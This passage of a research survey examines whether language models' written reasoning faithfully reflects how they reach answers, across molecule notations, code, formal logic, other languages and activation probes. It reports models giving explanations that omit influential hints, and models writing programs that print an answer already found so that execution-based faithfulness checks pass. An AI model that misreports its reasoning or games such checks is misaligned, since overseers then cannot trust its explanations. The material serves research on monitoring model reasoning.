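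Suppose the S2L questions were similarly unbalanced. A model that ignores the molecule and gives the common answer on a share q of the questions would then have an accuracy of

A = 0.68q + 0.32(1 − q) = 0.32 + 0.36q.

A model that ignored the molecule and gave the more common answer 23 percent of the time would be right about 40 percent of the time. Giving that answer 74 percent of the time would raise its accuracy to about 59 percent, which matches GPT-4's whole improvement with the translator's name. Always giving it would score 68 percent, more than GPT-4 scored in any condition. So GPT-4 might have learned nothing about individual molecules from the names and only given the common answer more often. In that case, an explanation of its answers in terms of functional groups would have been false with or without the name.

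In *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) used a score that doesn't reward this shift. For single yes/no decisions, their ROC-AUC is the average of the model's accuracy on the true "yes" cases and its accuracy on the true "no" cases, so giving the same answer every time scores 50, whatever the balance of yes and no cases. They replaced the SMILES string outright and tested names alongside InChI, a string notation that has the chemical formula near the start. In InChI, dichloromethane is `1S/CH2Cl2/c2-1-3/h1H2`.

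| Model, blood-brain barrier, no examples | SMILES | InChI | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 66.4 |

Names raised all four models' scores by five to eight points, so at least some of the benefit is probably real. The test set had only 194 molecules, but the advantage of names over SMILES was statistically significant when pooled over all the paper's tasks and models. Results on BACE were again mixed. Names raised Gemini's score by 13 points, lowered GPT-4o's by six, and barely changed the other two.

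In the InChI column, two of the four models did better than they did with names, even though InChI contains no words. This is some evidence against the idea that words are what helps.

### Three explanations of the gain

A model might receive `CCCO` with the name propan-1-ol, predict that the molecule will enter the brain, and explain that it considered the hydroxyl group and the short carbon chain. Whether the explanation is true depends on why the name helped.

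The chemical name may have made the functional groups easier for the model to find. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* notes that tokenization can split SMILES strings into pieces that don't correspond to parts of the molecule. If this is the reason, the model's reports about functional groups should be true more often when it has the name.

The name may have led the model to recall something it had read about the substance. Its report of how it reached the answer would then be false, even if every chemical statement in it were correct. An example from Baker et al. shows how hard this is to detect. Llama 3.1 received the SMILES string for chloroform and reasoned that a small, non-polar, fat-soluble molecule should reach the brain. The chemistry is sound, but chloroform is also a famous anaesthetic, and a model that recognized it could have known the answer before it wrote any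 reasoning.

*Information from the translator.* STOUT may have done the difficult part, identifying the chemical groups in the string, much as the counting program did for the number sequences. If so, the model could correctly report that it considered the hydroxyl group, but it would be wrong to say that it identified the group from the string.

GPT-4's own descriptions, written without an outside tool, brought 12.8 of the 18.6 points gained on the blood-brain barrier task, so the translator can't account for the whole gain. It is harder to tell whether names help through parsing or recall. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, compared nine notations on 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Names were best, or tied for best, with all 16 models for matching molecules to descriptions. However, such descriptions often contain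 fragments of the systematic name, so the models may have been matching words. For identifying functional groups, names were among the best notations with only four models, while CML, a verbose format that lists every atom and bond, was among the best with nine.

MolJSON, another explicit format, also did well on structural tasks. It first appeared in April 2026, after all 16 models had been released, so they can't have read facts associated with MolJSON strings. Familiarity with the notation therefore can't explain the benefit. This makes the parsing explanation more credible in general, but doesn't show that names work in the same way.

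### Tests that would separate them

The simplest test is to put a wrong name beside a correct string. Researchers could pair `CCCO`, which has a hydroxyl group, with "propanal", the name of a molecule that has a double-bonded oxygen instead. If the model's prediction shifts towards its prediction for propanal, the model is relying on the name. If it then attributes its answer to the hydroxyl group, which only the string contains, the explanation is false.

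This test can't separate parsing from recall, since a model might follow the wrong name either because it reads "al" as a functional group or because it remembers facts about propanal. Three further comparisons would help:

- Correct names for newly designed molecules that no text has discussed. Parsing would still help here, but there would be nothing to recall.
- Common names in place of systematic ones. "Quinine" does not spell out the molecule's structure, so if it helps as much as the long IUPAC name, recall is the likelier reason.
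- A plain list of functional groups, produced by software, without any name. If this helps as much as the name does, the model mainly needed someone else to do the parsing.

In each condition, the researchers would also ask the model what it had relied on. D would be the share of reports that credit the name when changing the name changes the prediction, minus the share that credit it when changing the name does not.

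### How well newer models convert between notations

A model that can translate SMILES strings into chemical names needs no separate translator, and its success would be some evidence that it can parse the strings. Earlier general-purpose models got almost none of these names right. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) found that three reasoning models, o3-mini, Gemini Pro 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, correctly named 29 to 44 percent of a set of drug-like molecules. Because a molecule can have several valid names, any name counted as correct if a parsing program could turn it back into the right structure.

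Yan and colleagues got a very different result for o3-mini, an accuracy of 0.3 percent. The molecules, prompts and reasoning settings may all have differed, and a stricter rule for what counts as a correct name would lower the score further. Quoting either figure as the model's ability without its scoring rule would be unwise.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but started from common names such as quinine. Accuracy ranged from 44.5 to 78.8 percent for giving the IUPAC name and from 29.4 to 56.6 percent for writing the SMILES string. On questions about properties, the reasoning models reached about 90 percent. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can generally link a compound to its properties once they have recognized it. Recall could produce the same result, because a model can state what quinine does without being able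 to write down its structure. There were only 50 questions, and the property questions were separate from the naming ones, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The strongest evidence that conversion can rely on memory comes from a training experiment in *MolReps* (Deng and Morris, 2026). Deng and Morris trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to convert 200 molecules between notations, then tested it on conversions it had not practised. For molecules it had seen in training, the share of its valid outputs that described the right molecule rose from 4.01 to 75.13 percent. For 20 new molecules, this share fell from 3.86 to 3.09 percent, even though the share of its outputs that were valid strings rose from 20.35 to 58.12 percent.

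So the model had learned what well-formed strings look like and which strings belong to the molecules it had seen, but not the general rule for converting them. Any explanation that it reached a correct answer by tracing the chain atom by atom would very likely have been false. The training set had only two hundred molecules, and a larger one might teach the rule.

### One molecule, two answers

If a model predicts from functional groups, its prediction shouldn't depend on whether a molecule is written as a SMILES string or an IUPAC name, because the groups are the same in both. Yan and colleagues tested this by giving models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Opus the ingredients of 300 chemical reactions in each notation and asking for the product. The two predictions agreed in at most 1 percent of cases beyond what chance would produce.

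This result is less damning than it sounds, because the task is hard and open-ended, and two wrong answers will rarely match. Yes/no questions are an easier test. The researchers trained three smaller models on molecules in both notations. On questions about the blood-brain barrier, these models gave the same answer in both notations for 84 to 86 percent of the molecules, so the prediction still depended on the notation for roughly one molecule in seven.

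These disagreements can expose false reports without examining the model's internals. Suppose the model answers "yes" when given the string and "no" when given the name, and cites the same hydroxyl group for both answers. The group can't explain why the answers differ, so at least one report leaves out something that mattered. The model may have failed to find the group in one notation, or recalled a fact when given the other.

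Agreement between the two notations proves much less. On a set of questions about toxicity in clinical trials, a trained Mistral 7B gave the same answer in both notations every time and was right 92.4 percent of the time in each. By the same estimate as before, 92.4 percent is also the share of the more common answer. The model had probably learned to give that answer to every question, which would make it perfectly consistent without using any chemistry. Yan et al. also trained models with a penalty for answering differently in the two notations. Agreement on questions about the blood-brain barrier rose to between 89 and 92 percent, but accuracy across their tasks stayed largely unchanged.

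Raja and colleagues examined models' activations and attention for signs that the notation changes the computation. The activations clustered by notation, which suggests that the models did not convert the different versions of a molecule into one common form, although strings that look so different would produce some clustering anyway. In Qwen3-4B, attention between the parts of the molecule was about 20 times stronger for SMILES than for the explicit formats. The researchers did not use ablation or patching to test what the predictions depended on, so these differences don't show whether the model used functional groups with either kind of notation.

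### Does the written chemistry drive the prediction?

Runcie and colleagues found that reasoning models at their highest settings answered 50 to 57 percent of 816 chemistry questions correctly, compared with 3 to 7 percent for non-reasoning models. More reasoning generally led to more correct answers, and the reasoning text often resembled a chemist's working. They caution that this text may not describe how the model reached its answer. They had just summaries of the reasoning for most models, because only DeepSeek R1 provided the full text.

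In one of their tasks, the models had to find the shortest path between two atoms. For a difficult case, o3-mini's summary suggested that it had built a graph of the molecule and searched it. At its highest setting, the model got 89 percent of these questions right when the strings listed the atoms in a standard order, but it did substantially worse when the order was random. Once the graph exists, searching it doesn't depend on the order in which the atoms were listed. The model may have struggled to build the graph from an unfamiliar string, or it may have used a shortcut that works only on standard strings, and the summary would look equally reasonable in both cases.

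Training on well-written reasoning doesn't guarantee faithful self-reports either. In *Chem-R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model write out chemical reasoning to train a smaller model. They gave the teacher the functional groups and the correct answer in advance, then removed the answer from its text and kept the example only if the teacher could recover the answer from the remaining steps. This filter ensures that the steps lead to the answer, but because the teacher already knew the answer when it wrote them, they are closer to a justification than to a record of how anyone found it. A smaller model trained on these examples might come to rely on its own steps, or it might learn to justify a guess in terms of functional groups.

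Comparing a model's reasoning with an expert's can show whether the reasoning is plausible, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. Hu and colleagues describe one such benchmark, SUPERChem, which scores how well the reasoning follows solutions written by experts and is useful for finding chemical errors. To test for dependence, researchers could edit the steps, as Lanham and colleagues did, and check whether the answer changes. For instance, they could replace "hydroxyl group" with "double-bonded oxygen" halfway through. The replacement must be one that ought to change the answer, because otherwise an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the model used the steps.

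## Reasoning steps written in code, formal logic or another language

A model can work through the same question in English, Python or Swahili, and the choice may affect its computation. A computer can also run code, unlike prose, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it.

### Writing a program and running it

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave models the same problems under three conditions:

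- *Prose.* The model reasoned in ordinary language, and the prompt forbade code.
- *Simulated code.* The model wrote a Python program, worked through it in its own text and gave the answer it arrived at.
- *Executed code.* A Python interpreter ran that same program, and its output counted as the answer.

The 1,113 problems came from 40 tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, string matching and finding shortest paths. Each of six models attempted every problem three times with different random seeds, for a total of 20,034 runs per condition.

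| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | 17.37% |
| Executed code | 48.84% |

Average accuracy was 0.15 points higher with simulated code than with prose (calculated before rounding), with a 95 percent interval from −0.30 to 0.61. So notation alone made no detectable difference to the average, while running the program added 31.47 points. The effect of notation varied slightly by model. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.2 points lower with simulated code than with prose, and Codestral, a programming model, scored 0.8 points higher.

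Tong and colleagues scored only answers, but their paired results also bear on faithfulness. In 33.08 percent of runs, the program was correct but the model's simulation of it ended in a wrong answer. In another 1.61 percent, the program failed but the model still answered correctly. So in at least 34.7 percent of runs, the model's answer was not the output of the program it had just written. In most of these cases, the model probably tried to follow the program and lost track. But Tong and colleagues point out that a model may also partly ignore its program and answer from the question. A program that the model only simulates is an ordinary chain of thought, and readers can't assume that the answer follows from it.

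The scores are low, partly because the six models are small or old (the other four are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x22B). On ten of the 40 tasks, every model scored zero in every condition, so those tasks provide no evidence about whether notation has an effect. One of the ten includes sorting, which Python does easily, so some of the zeros may come from the expected answer format.

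The researchers also tested two stronger models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 got 42.6 percent right in prose, 41.4 percent with simulated code and 54.0 percent with executed code, so notation again mattered little and running the program helped less than before. The Claude Opus 4.6 results are not useful evidence either way, because the scoring script apparently could not read many of the answers. Claude scored 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5 percent in the same three conditions, but those percentages cover only 330, 158 and 138 answers. Counting the missing answers as wrong changes the scores to 49.7, 33.1 and 30.6 percent, which reverses the order.

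To explain why prose and simulated code came out so close, Tong and colleagues treat a piece of reasoning as a core B, which determines the answer, plus wording U, which does not. They assume that prose has all the variation in wording that code has, plus some extra. For a linear predictor that gives the wording weights v, the expected squared error is

R = R(core) + vᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance of the wording. Extra variation can only increase the second term, so prose can't beat code. The assumption does most of the work here, since it rules out from the start that the extra words contain anything useful.

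In a related test, the researchers had models translate their programs into prose, then supplied that prose with the question. Given ten example translations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0 percent without reasoning, 52.0 percent with the translated program and 56.5 percent with its original prose reasoning. The paper reports no significant difference between the two kinds of prose across the models tested, but with Haiku, translated programs did worse in all seven versions of the test, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. The original prose may have included intermediate results, which a program only gives instructions for computing.

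### Faithfulness by execution

Running the program can also make the explanation faithful. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model translate the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver compute the answer from those steps. Because the answer comes from the chain, the chain is certain to be a faithful explanation of it.

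Suppose a model is asked what three tickets at 12 dollars each cost with 5 dollars off the total, and it writes `12 * 3 - 5`. The interpreter returns 31, and if someone changes the 5 to a 6, it returns 30. The answer depends on the written steps because the interpreter computes it from them. When the steps are in prose, researchers need editing tests like Lanham's to find out whether the answer depends on them, and those tests often mislead.

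*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for logic problems but guarantees faithfulness only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. That condition seems to confuse faithfulness with correctness. If the model wrongly writes `12 * 3 + 5`, the program still faithfully explains the answer 41. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that wrong answers have faithful explanations too. The mistake is in translating the question into the program, and a user who reads the program has a fair chance of spotting it.

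Turning the solver's result back into ordinary language can also introduce errors. In *Logic-LM*, this final step can use fixed rules or a language model, and the model might report the result wrongly. The guarantee covers only the step from the program to its output, not the writing of the program or the report of the result.

### How the model arrived at the program

An executed program shows how the computer got 31, but not why the model chose to multiply first or whether it had already worked out the answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined what reasoning models write before the program. They gave three openly available models (versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS) scheduling, logic and block-stacking problems, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85 percent of 2,000 runs, the models still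 tried out or ruled out possible solutions in their reasoning. In 77 percent, those passages contained a complete answer.

In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in three chairs, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in the first chair. A program could try all six orders and return one that fits. Another could just print "Ann, Bob, Cy", because the model had already found this order in its reasoning. In both cases, running the program produces the answer, so both programs pass the test of faithfulness by execution, but the second doesn't explain how the model found the order.

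Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took all or part of their answer from the reasoning: 47 printed it, 88 fixed some of the decisions in advance, and 28 set up the search to return it. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 printing programs, all in Python for the meeting-planning task. Checking outputs doesn't catch programs that print a correct answer, and all 26 of them passed. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 printing programs was right, compared with 32 percent of the 84 programs that ran their own search.

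Searching programs are also somewhat suspect, because 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The model may have misunderstood the problem and carried the misunderstanding into both. Another language model sorted the programs, and it may also have missed some subtle borrowing. A human who saw its evidence agreed with it on 38 of 40 programs.

Warning the models not to solve the problem in advance reduced such solving by only about a quarter. With the warnings, GPT-OSS almost stopped printing finished meeting plans, but it still wrote programs that followed an order of meetings chosen in the reasoning. Amonkar and colleagues got a much larger reduction by replacing the names, times and places in the scheduling problems with placeholders such as "Person1" and giving the program the real values only when it ran. GPT-OSS and Qwen then spent 97 percent less text on solving,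 with no loss of accuracy. Because the models had never seen the values, they couldn't print the answer, and the program had to compute it.

This makes the guarantee considerably more useful, at least for problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure. Explaining why the model encoded the problem the way it did still requires looking at its activations.

### The choice of formal language

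The notation of the program also affected how much of the solving the models did beforehand, even when the question was the same. For meeting planning, the share of the reasoning devoted to solving was 20 percentage points higher when the models wrote Python than when they wrote for Z3, a solver that takes a list of conditions and finds values that meet them. In Python, the model has to design the search itself.

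In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) tested whether the choice of formal language affects accuracy. Seven models translated logic problems into four formal languages, and a solver worked out the answers. Averaged over two datasets, accuracy was 45.8 percent with Pyke and 53.9 percent with answer set programming, which both express a problem as rules. With first-order logic, it was 60.4 percent in the format of NLTK, a Python library, and 65.3 percent in a notation that the researchers' own software converted to the NLTK format.

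The two versions of first-order logic make the cleanest comparison, because the same theorem prover solved both and only the notation the model had to write was different. The gap of 4.9 points is suggestive, but the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.9 points. To see where it comes from, one can split the score:

overall accuracy = share of valid translations × share of valid translations with the right answer.

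The first factor was higher without the NLTK format, which means the models made fewer grammatical errors. The second was similar for the two notations, so there is little sign that the models reasoned better about the problem.

No language was best for every model. Llama-8B averaged 6.8 percent with answer set programming and 54.9 percent with the NLTK format. DeepSeek-R1, when allowed long outputs, did best with answer set programming, at 88.8 percent. Many of the differences within a single model were too small to distinguish from chance.

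None of this affects faithfulness by execution, which holds equally in all four languages. The choice of language changes how often the translation is right and perhaps how easily a reader can check it. However, Beiser and colleagues deliberately used no backup when a translation failed. A system that falls back on the model's own answer loses the guarantee of faithfulness on the questions that were hard to translate.

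Repairing failed programs carries a risk too. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, so many programs contained errors that the researchers sent them back to the model with the error message, up to three times. A model could remove an error by dropping a legal condition, and the program would then be a faithful account of the answer to a different question. The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it represents the problem correctly. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, 70 percent of the failed programs gave a wrong answer and only 9 percent had a syntax error.

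### Formulas that agree with numbers

A formula can also serve as an explanation of an answer that wasn't computed from it. Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, gave arithmetic word problems to a version of GPT-3 twice, once with numbers and once with letters in their place. They then checked whether the model's formula for the second version, with the numbers filled in, gave its answer to the first. For example, if the model answered 2 to the first version and `w - x - y` to the second, they would check whether `w - x - y` equaled 2.

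When the model reasoned step by step, it got 68.9 percent of the numeric problems and 64.2 percent of the symbolic ones right, but its formula matched its numeric answer only 51.2 percent of the time. In the other cases, the formula can't accurately describe how the model got its number, unless the model made an arithmetic error.

As with the two notations for molecules, agreement proves less than disagreement does. Two correct answers always agree, however the model reached them, so

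agreement ≥ 0.689 + 0.642 − 1 = 0.331.

If a model were 95 percent accurate on both versions, its answers would agree at least 90 percent of the time, even if it computed them in unrelated ways. Different formulas can also give the same value, as `w + x` and `w * x` do when `w` and `x` are both 2.

When the letters i, j, k and l replaced w, x, y and z, symbolic accuracy fell from 64.2 to 58.4 percent and agreement from 51.2 to 47.1 percent. Agreement may have fallen simply because accuracy did.

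Gaur and Saunshi raised agreement to 74.0 percent by showing the model its numeric solution before asking for the formula and, if the two still disagreed, telling it to copy the numeric answer. The numbers were already fixed by then, so the computation behind them could not have changed. The model had become better at finding a formula to fit a known answer. They also mention a sounder method, which is to get the formula first and have a calculator fill in the numbers. Agreement is then guaranteed to be 100 percent, and the formula is faithful because executing it produces the answer, but accuracy is 4.7 points lower than when the model solves the numeric problems directly.

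### Reasoning in other human languages

Reasoning steps in a human language can't be executed like code, so testing whether the answer depends on them again requires editing the steps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing faithfulness across notations. It used school mathematics problems in eleven languages, including English, German, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Telugu, and openly available models of various sizes.

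Getting a model to reason in a given language is difficult. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, R1-Qwen-7B wrote only 16 percent of its reasoning in Yoruba when told to use that language, and its accuracy was 26 percent. When the researchers began its reasoning with a Yoruba sentence, the share rose to 97 percent and accuracy dropped to 8 percent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer.

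The faithfulness tests used reasoning that the researchers had started in the language of the question. They removed the first, middle or last third of the reasoning, or changed a number in its last sentence, and had the model answer again. The table gives some results for R1-Qwen-32B, with losses relative to the model's original accuracy in each language.

| Language | Accuracy lost, last third removed | Accuracy lost, number altered | Answers that repeat the altered number |
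|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| German | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Chinese | 16% | 71% | 59% |
| Thai | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 43% | 73% | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their written reasoning more in other languages than in English. For R1-Qwen-32B, the test that altered numbers in the reasoning supports this, but the test that removed text does not, since accuracy fell more in English than in Chinese or Thai. The pattern also varies between models. R1-Qwen-7B repeated the altered number in 56 percent of its English answers, about as often as in German. R1-Llama-70B repeated it least often in Chinese, at 7 percent. The two Qwen3 models repeated it in at most 10 percent of their answers, except that the larger one did so in 20 percent of its Telugu answers. Yet both lost most of their accuracy when the last third of the reasoning was removed. The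 Qwen3 models therefore appear largely independent of their reasoning when numbers are altered, but highly dependent on it when text is removed.

Competence could account for much of this, because a model that rarely answers correctly has little accuracy to lose. In Swahili, R1-Qwen-7B lost only 3 points when the number was wrong, but it started at about 5 percent accuracy. Removing the last third of the Telugu reasoning raised R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 22 points. The reasoning clearly influenced those answers, yet a measure based on lost accuracy would count this as negative faithfulness.

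The share of answers that repeat the altered number avoids that problem, but a model that is good at mathematics in English may notice the error and correct it. Let r be the probability that the model uses the last sentence, and c the probability that it corrects a wrong number there. The share of answers that repeat the number is then r(1 − c). If r is 0.9 in both languages, but c is 0.8 in English and 0.2 in Swahili, the shares are 18 and 72 percent. English would look much less faithful, although the model used its reasoning equally often in both languages. The low English figure appears in the larger Qwen models but not in the 7-billion-parameter one, which fits this explanation, though Zhao and colleagues also suggest that larger models may have memorized some answers.

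Researchers could control for competence by choosing problems that the model solves equally well in both languages without written steps, then changing the same number in matching reasoning. If the answers still followed the Swahili steps more often, a difference in competence would be a much less likely cause. Even then, a model that repeats a number from the last sentence may have copied it from there without using the earlier steps.

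Swapping reasoning between languages gives some idea of how much the language itself matters. R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87 percent when it was given its own Chinese reasoning, and its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40 percent with Telugu reasoning. Much of this must be because the Chinese reasoning was better. But the model also usually did better with Swahili or Telugu steps after translation software had put them into English. The translation may have corrected some mistakes. If it did not, the model made better use of the same steps in English, which would mean that the influence of written reasoning on an answer depends partly on its language.

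## When written reasoning is evidence of what was computed

Editing a written step can show that the answer depends on it, but it can't show when the model computed the answer. A model that computed its answer before writing anything might still change it when a number in the written reasoning is altered. To find out when the answer was computed, researchers have to track the model's activations as it writes.

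### Sums worked out during the writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did this with problems such as `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`. A model can't work out A when it reads the first equation, because B only comes later. Three solved examples in the prompt teach it to reply in a fixed form:

`A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6`

All problems of this type have the same layout and use single digits, so the researchers could train a separate probe for each combination of text position, layer and variable. Each probe predicted the variable's value from the activations at that position and layer. The researchers trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't score well by memorizing that 2+3 makes 5.

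The table gives the best accuracy that any probe reached with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Value | Before the model starts writing | While it writes | First readable (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50.5% | 100% | around `B=5` |
| A | 17.9% | about 100% | around `A=6` |

Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, gave similar results. Before the models wrote anything, probes for A, the final answer, were between 17.8 and 26.0 percent accurate. Five of the nine models had exactly 17.8 percent, which is probably what a probe gets by always naming the most common digit. The final answer was therefore essentially absent at that point. But for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe read B correctly 67.4 percent of the time from the problem alone. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed only when probe accuracy is above 90 percent, so their results don't show this early information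 about B.

They then used patching to see whether the head start mattered. Take a run on `A=2+B, B=1+3`, where the answer is 6. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a run on `A=1+B, B=2+4`, where the answer is 7, and left the written text as it was. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer often switched to 7 when the new activations came from the written steps, and rarely when they came from the problem statement. Patching the part of the problem where B was half readable had almost no effect on the value the model then wrote for B. Whatever it had worked out while reading, it apparently made little use of it. (Some of the other model families showed a weak effect.)

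The patching also shows which step each value came from. The 5 in `A=1+5` depended on the line `B=5` and hardly at all on the line `B=2+3` before it, so the model seems to have looked up the value it had written instead of adding again, as a person following the chain would. The chain is a faithful record of the intermediate values and the order in which they arose, but it does not describe how the network adds 2 and 3 within a forward pass.

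What a model leaves out of its written reasoning can also be some evidence of what it didn't compute. When the problem included an equation that the answer didn't need, such as `C=4+5`, Qwen2.5-7B left C out of its written steps, and no probe could decode C from the model with more than 44 percent accuracy. The model probably never fully computed C.

The experiment's design made this result more likely, partly because the examples in the prompt dictated every line and left no room for digression or justification. The written steps were also often unnecessary, since Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8 percent of the problems right when the examples contained only final answers. The model did more of the sum in advance when it couldn't write the steps down, and a probe's accuracy at reading A before the answer began rose from 17.9 to 40.8 percent. The finding therefore describes how the model computes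 when prompted to write in this format, and might not hold for another.

Written reasoning is less complete evidence of what was computed when it contains a mistake. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, the probes had often decoded the right one a little earlier. In one case, they decoded 4 for B before the model wrote 0. The written chain showed the error but not the earlier correct value.

The best evidence for faithful written reasoning therefore comes from text with almost no words. Faithfulness seems to depend on each line supplying a value that the next line uses, and "B equals five" might do that as well as `B=5`. Researchers could test this by training the same probes on the same problems written in words and comparing when each value becomes readable.

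### How much answers depend on ordinary reasoning

When a model reasons in free-form prose, the link between its steps and its answer is much less regular. Lanham and colleagues gave each of their editing tests a score, which is 0 if the edit never changes the answer and rises the more often it does. Here are five of their eight tasks.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, error inserted |
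|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 15.3 points | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easy school science | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out its reasoning made the model less accurate at choosing how a text continues, but its answers on that task depended on the reasoning more than its answers to elementary science questions did. Answers can depend on reasoning that makes them less accurate, so a gain in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for dependence.

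The same model wrote all of these chains in plain English, usually in three to six sentences, so its style is unlikely to explain why one truncation score is about 20 times another. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies on its steps when it can't do the task without them. They found that reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks, and that it changed fewer answers on easier addition problems. This is weak support, because Bentham and his co-authors later found that comparing answers with and without reasoning largely measures ability. The models also date from 2023.

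In their paraphrasing test, rewording the beginning of each chain of reasoning barely lowered accuracy. They didn't reword the last sentences because those usually give the answer away. If the wording can change this much with so little effect on accuracy, polishing it probably makes a chain more convincing but not more faithful, since the model would still use it the same way.

This argument is limited because the test measured accuracy, not whether each answer still followed from its steps. The test also compared one English wording with another, whereas turning a formula into words can change what a step contains, as it did with "the quantity a plus b over c". The model might then use the step differently.

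### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A model's answer may follow from its written steps even when something it doesn't mention determined which steps it wrote. Researchers can reveal this by planting hints. As *Lie to Me* recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

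*Lie to Me* extends the test to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Two methods were used to determine whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a panel of three models judged only the cases that a search for telltale phrases had not settled.

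| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
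| Overall | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion ranks first by phrase search but second from the bottom by Claude's judgment. This makes sense if models often mention the professor and then argue for the option on other grounds, because the phrase search counts the mention, while Claude looks for a sign that the opinion mattered. The models' ranks also differ between the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve by phrase search but seventh by Claude's judgment. By Claude's judgment, the models ranged from 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale).

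DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent with Claude as judge, nearly double its 2025 figure. The new hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and the model behind the interface may have changed, so the increase isn't evidence of progress.

The study's design limits what these percentages show about faithfulness in two ways. First, a model that was undecided may have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case it was right not to cite the hint as a cause. Second, the study classified only cases in which the answer had changed, so in the notation used earlier, it estimates h but not f, the probability of naming a cause that played no part. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would score 100 percent here but have a D of 0.

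A user who reads only the final answer and its explanation gets a much less complete report than the one in the reasoning text. A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. The gap may exist partly because final answers are usually brief.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

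Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the steps where a model finds its answer can be recognized from the text of its reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both remarks look like routine self-checking, but the first left the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.

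They got these figures by resampling. At every step, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original chain. A step's importance is the change in that share:

importance = P(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | text before it).

A step counted as consequential if it very probably moved the share by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the data came from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which solved 180 mathematics problems ten times each with their extended "thinking" mode off. Only about 2 percent of the steps in the smallest model's responses were consequential.

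In this experiment, Du and colleagues used four Qwen models as readers instead of people. The models rated the steps, and the researchers scored how well those ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest. Random ratings would score about 0.02, and perfect ratings would score below 1 because the estimates from 50 continuations are noisy. The best model scored one-ninth of what perfect ratings would.

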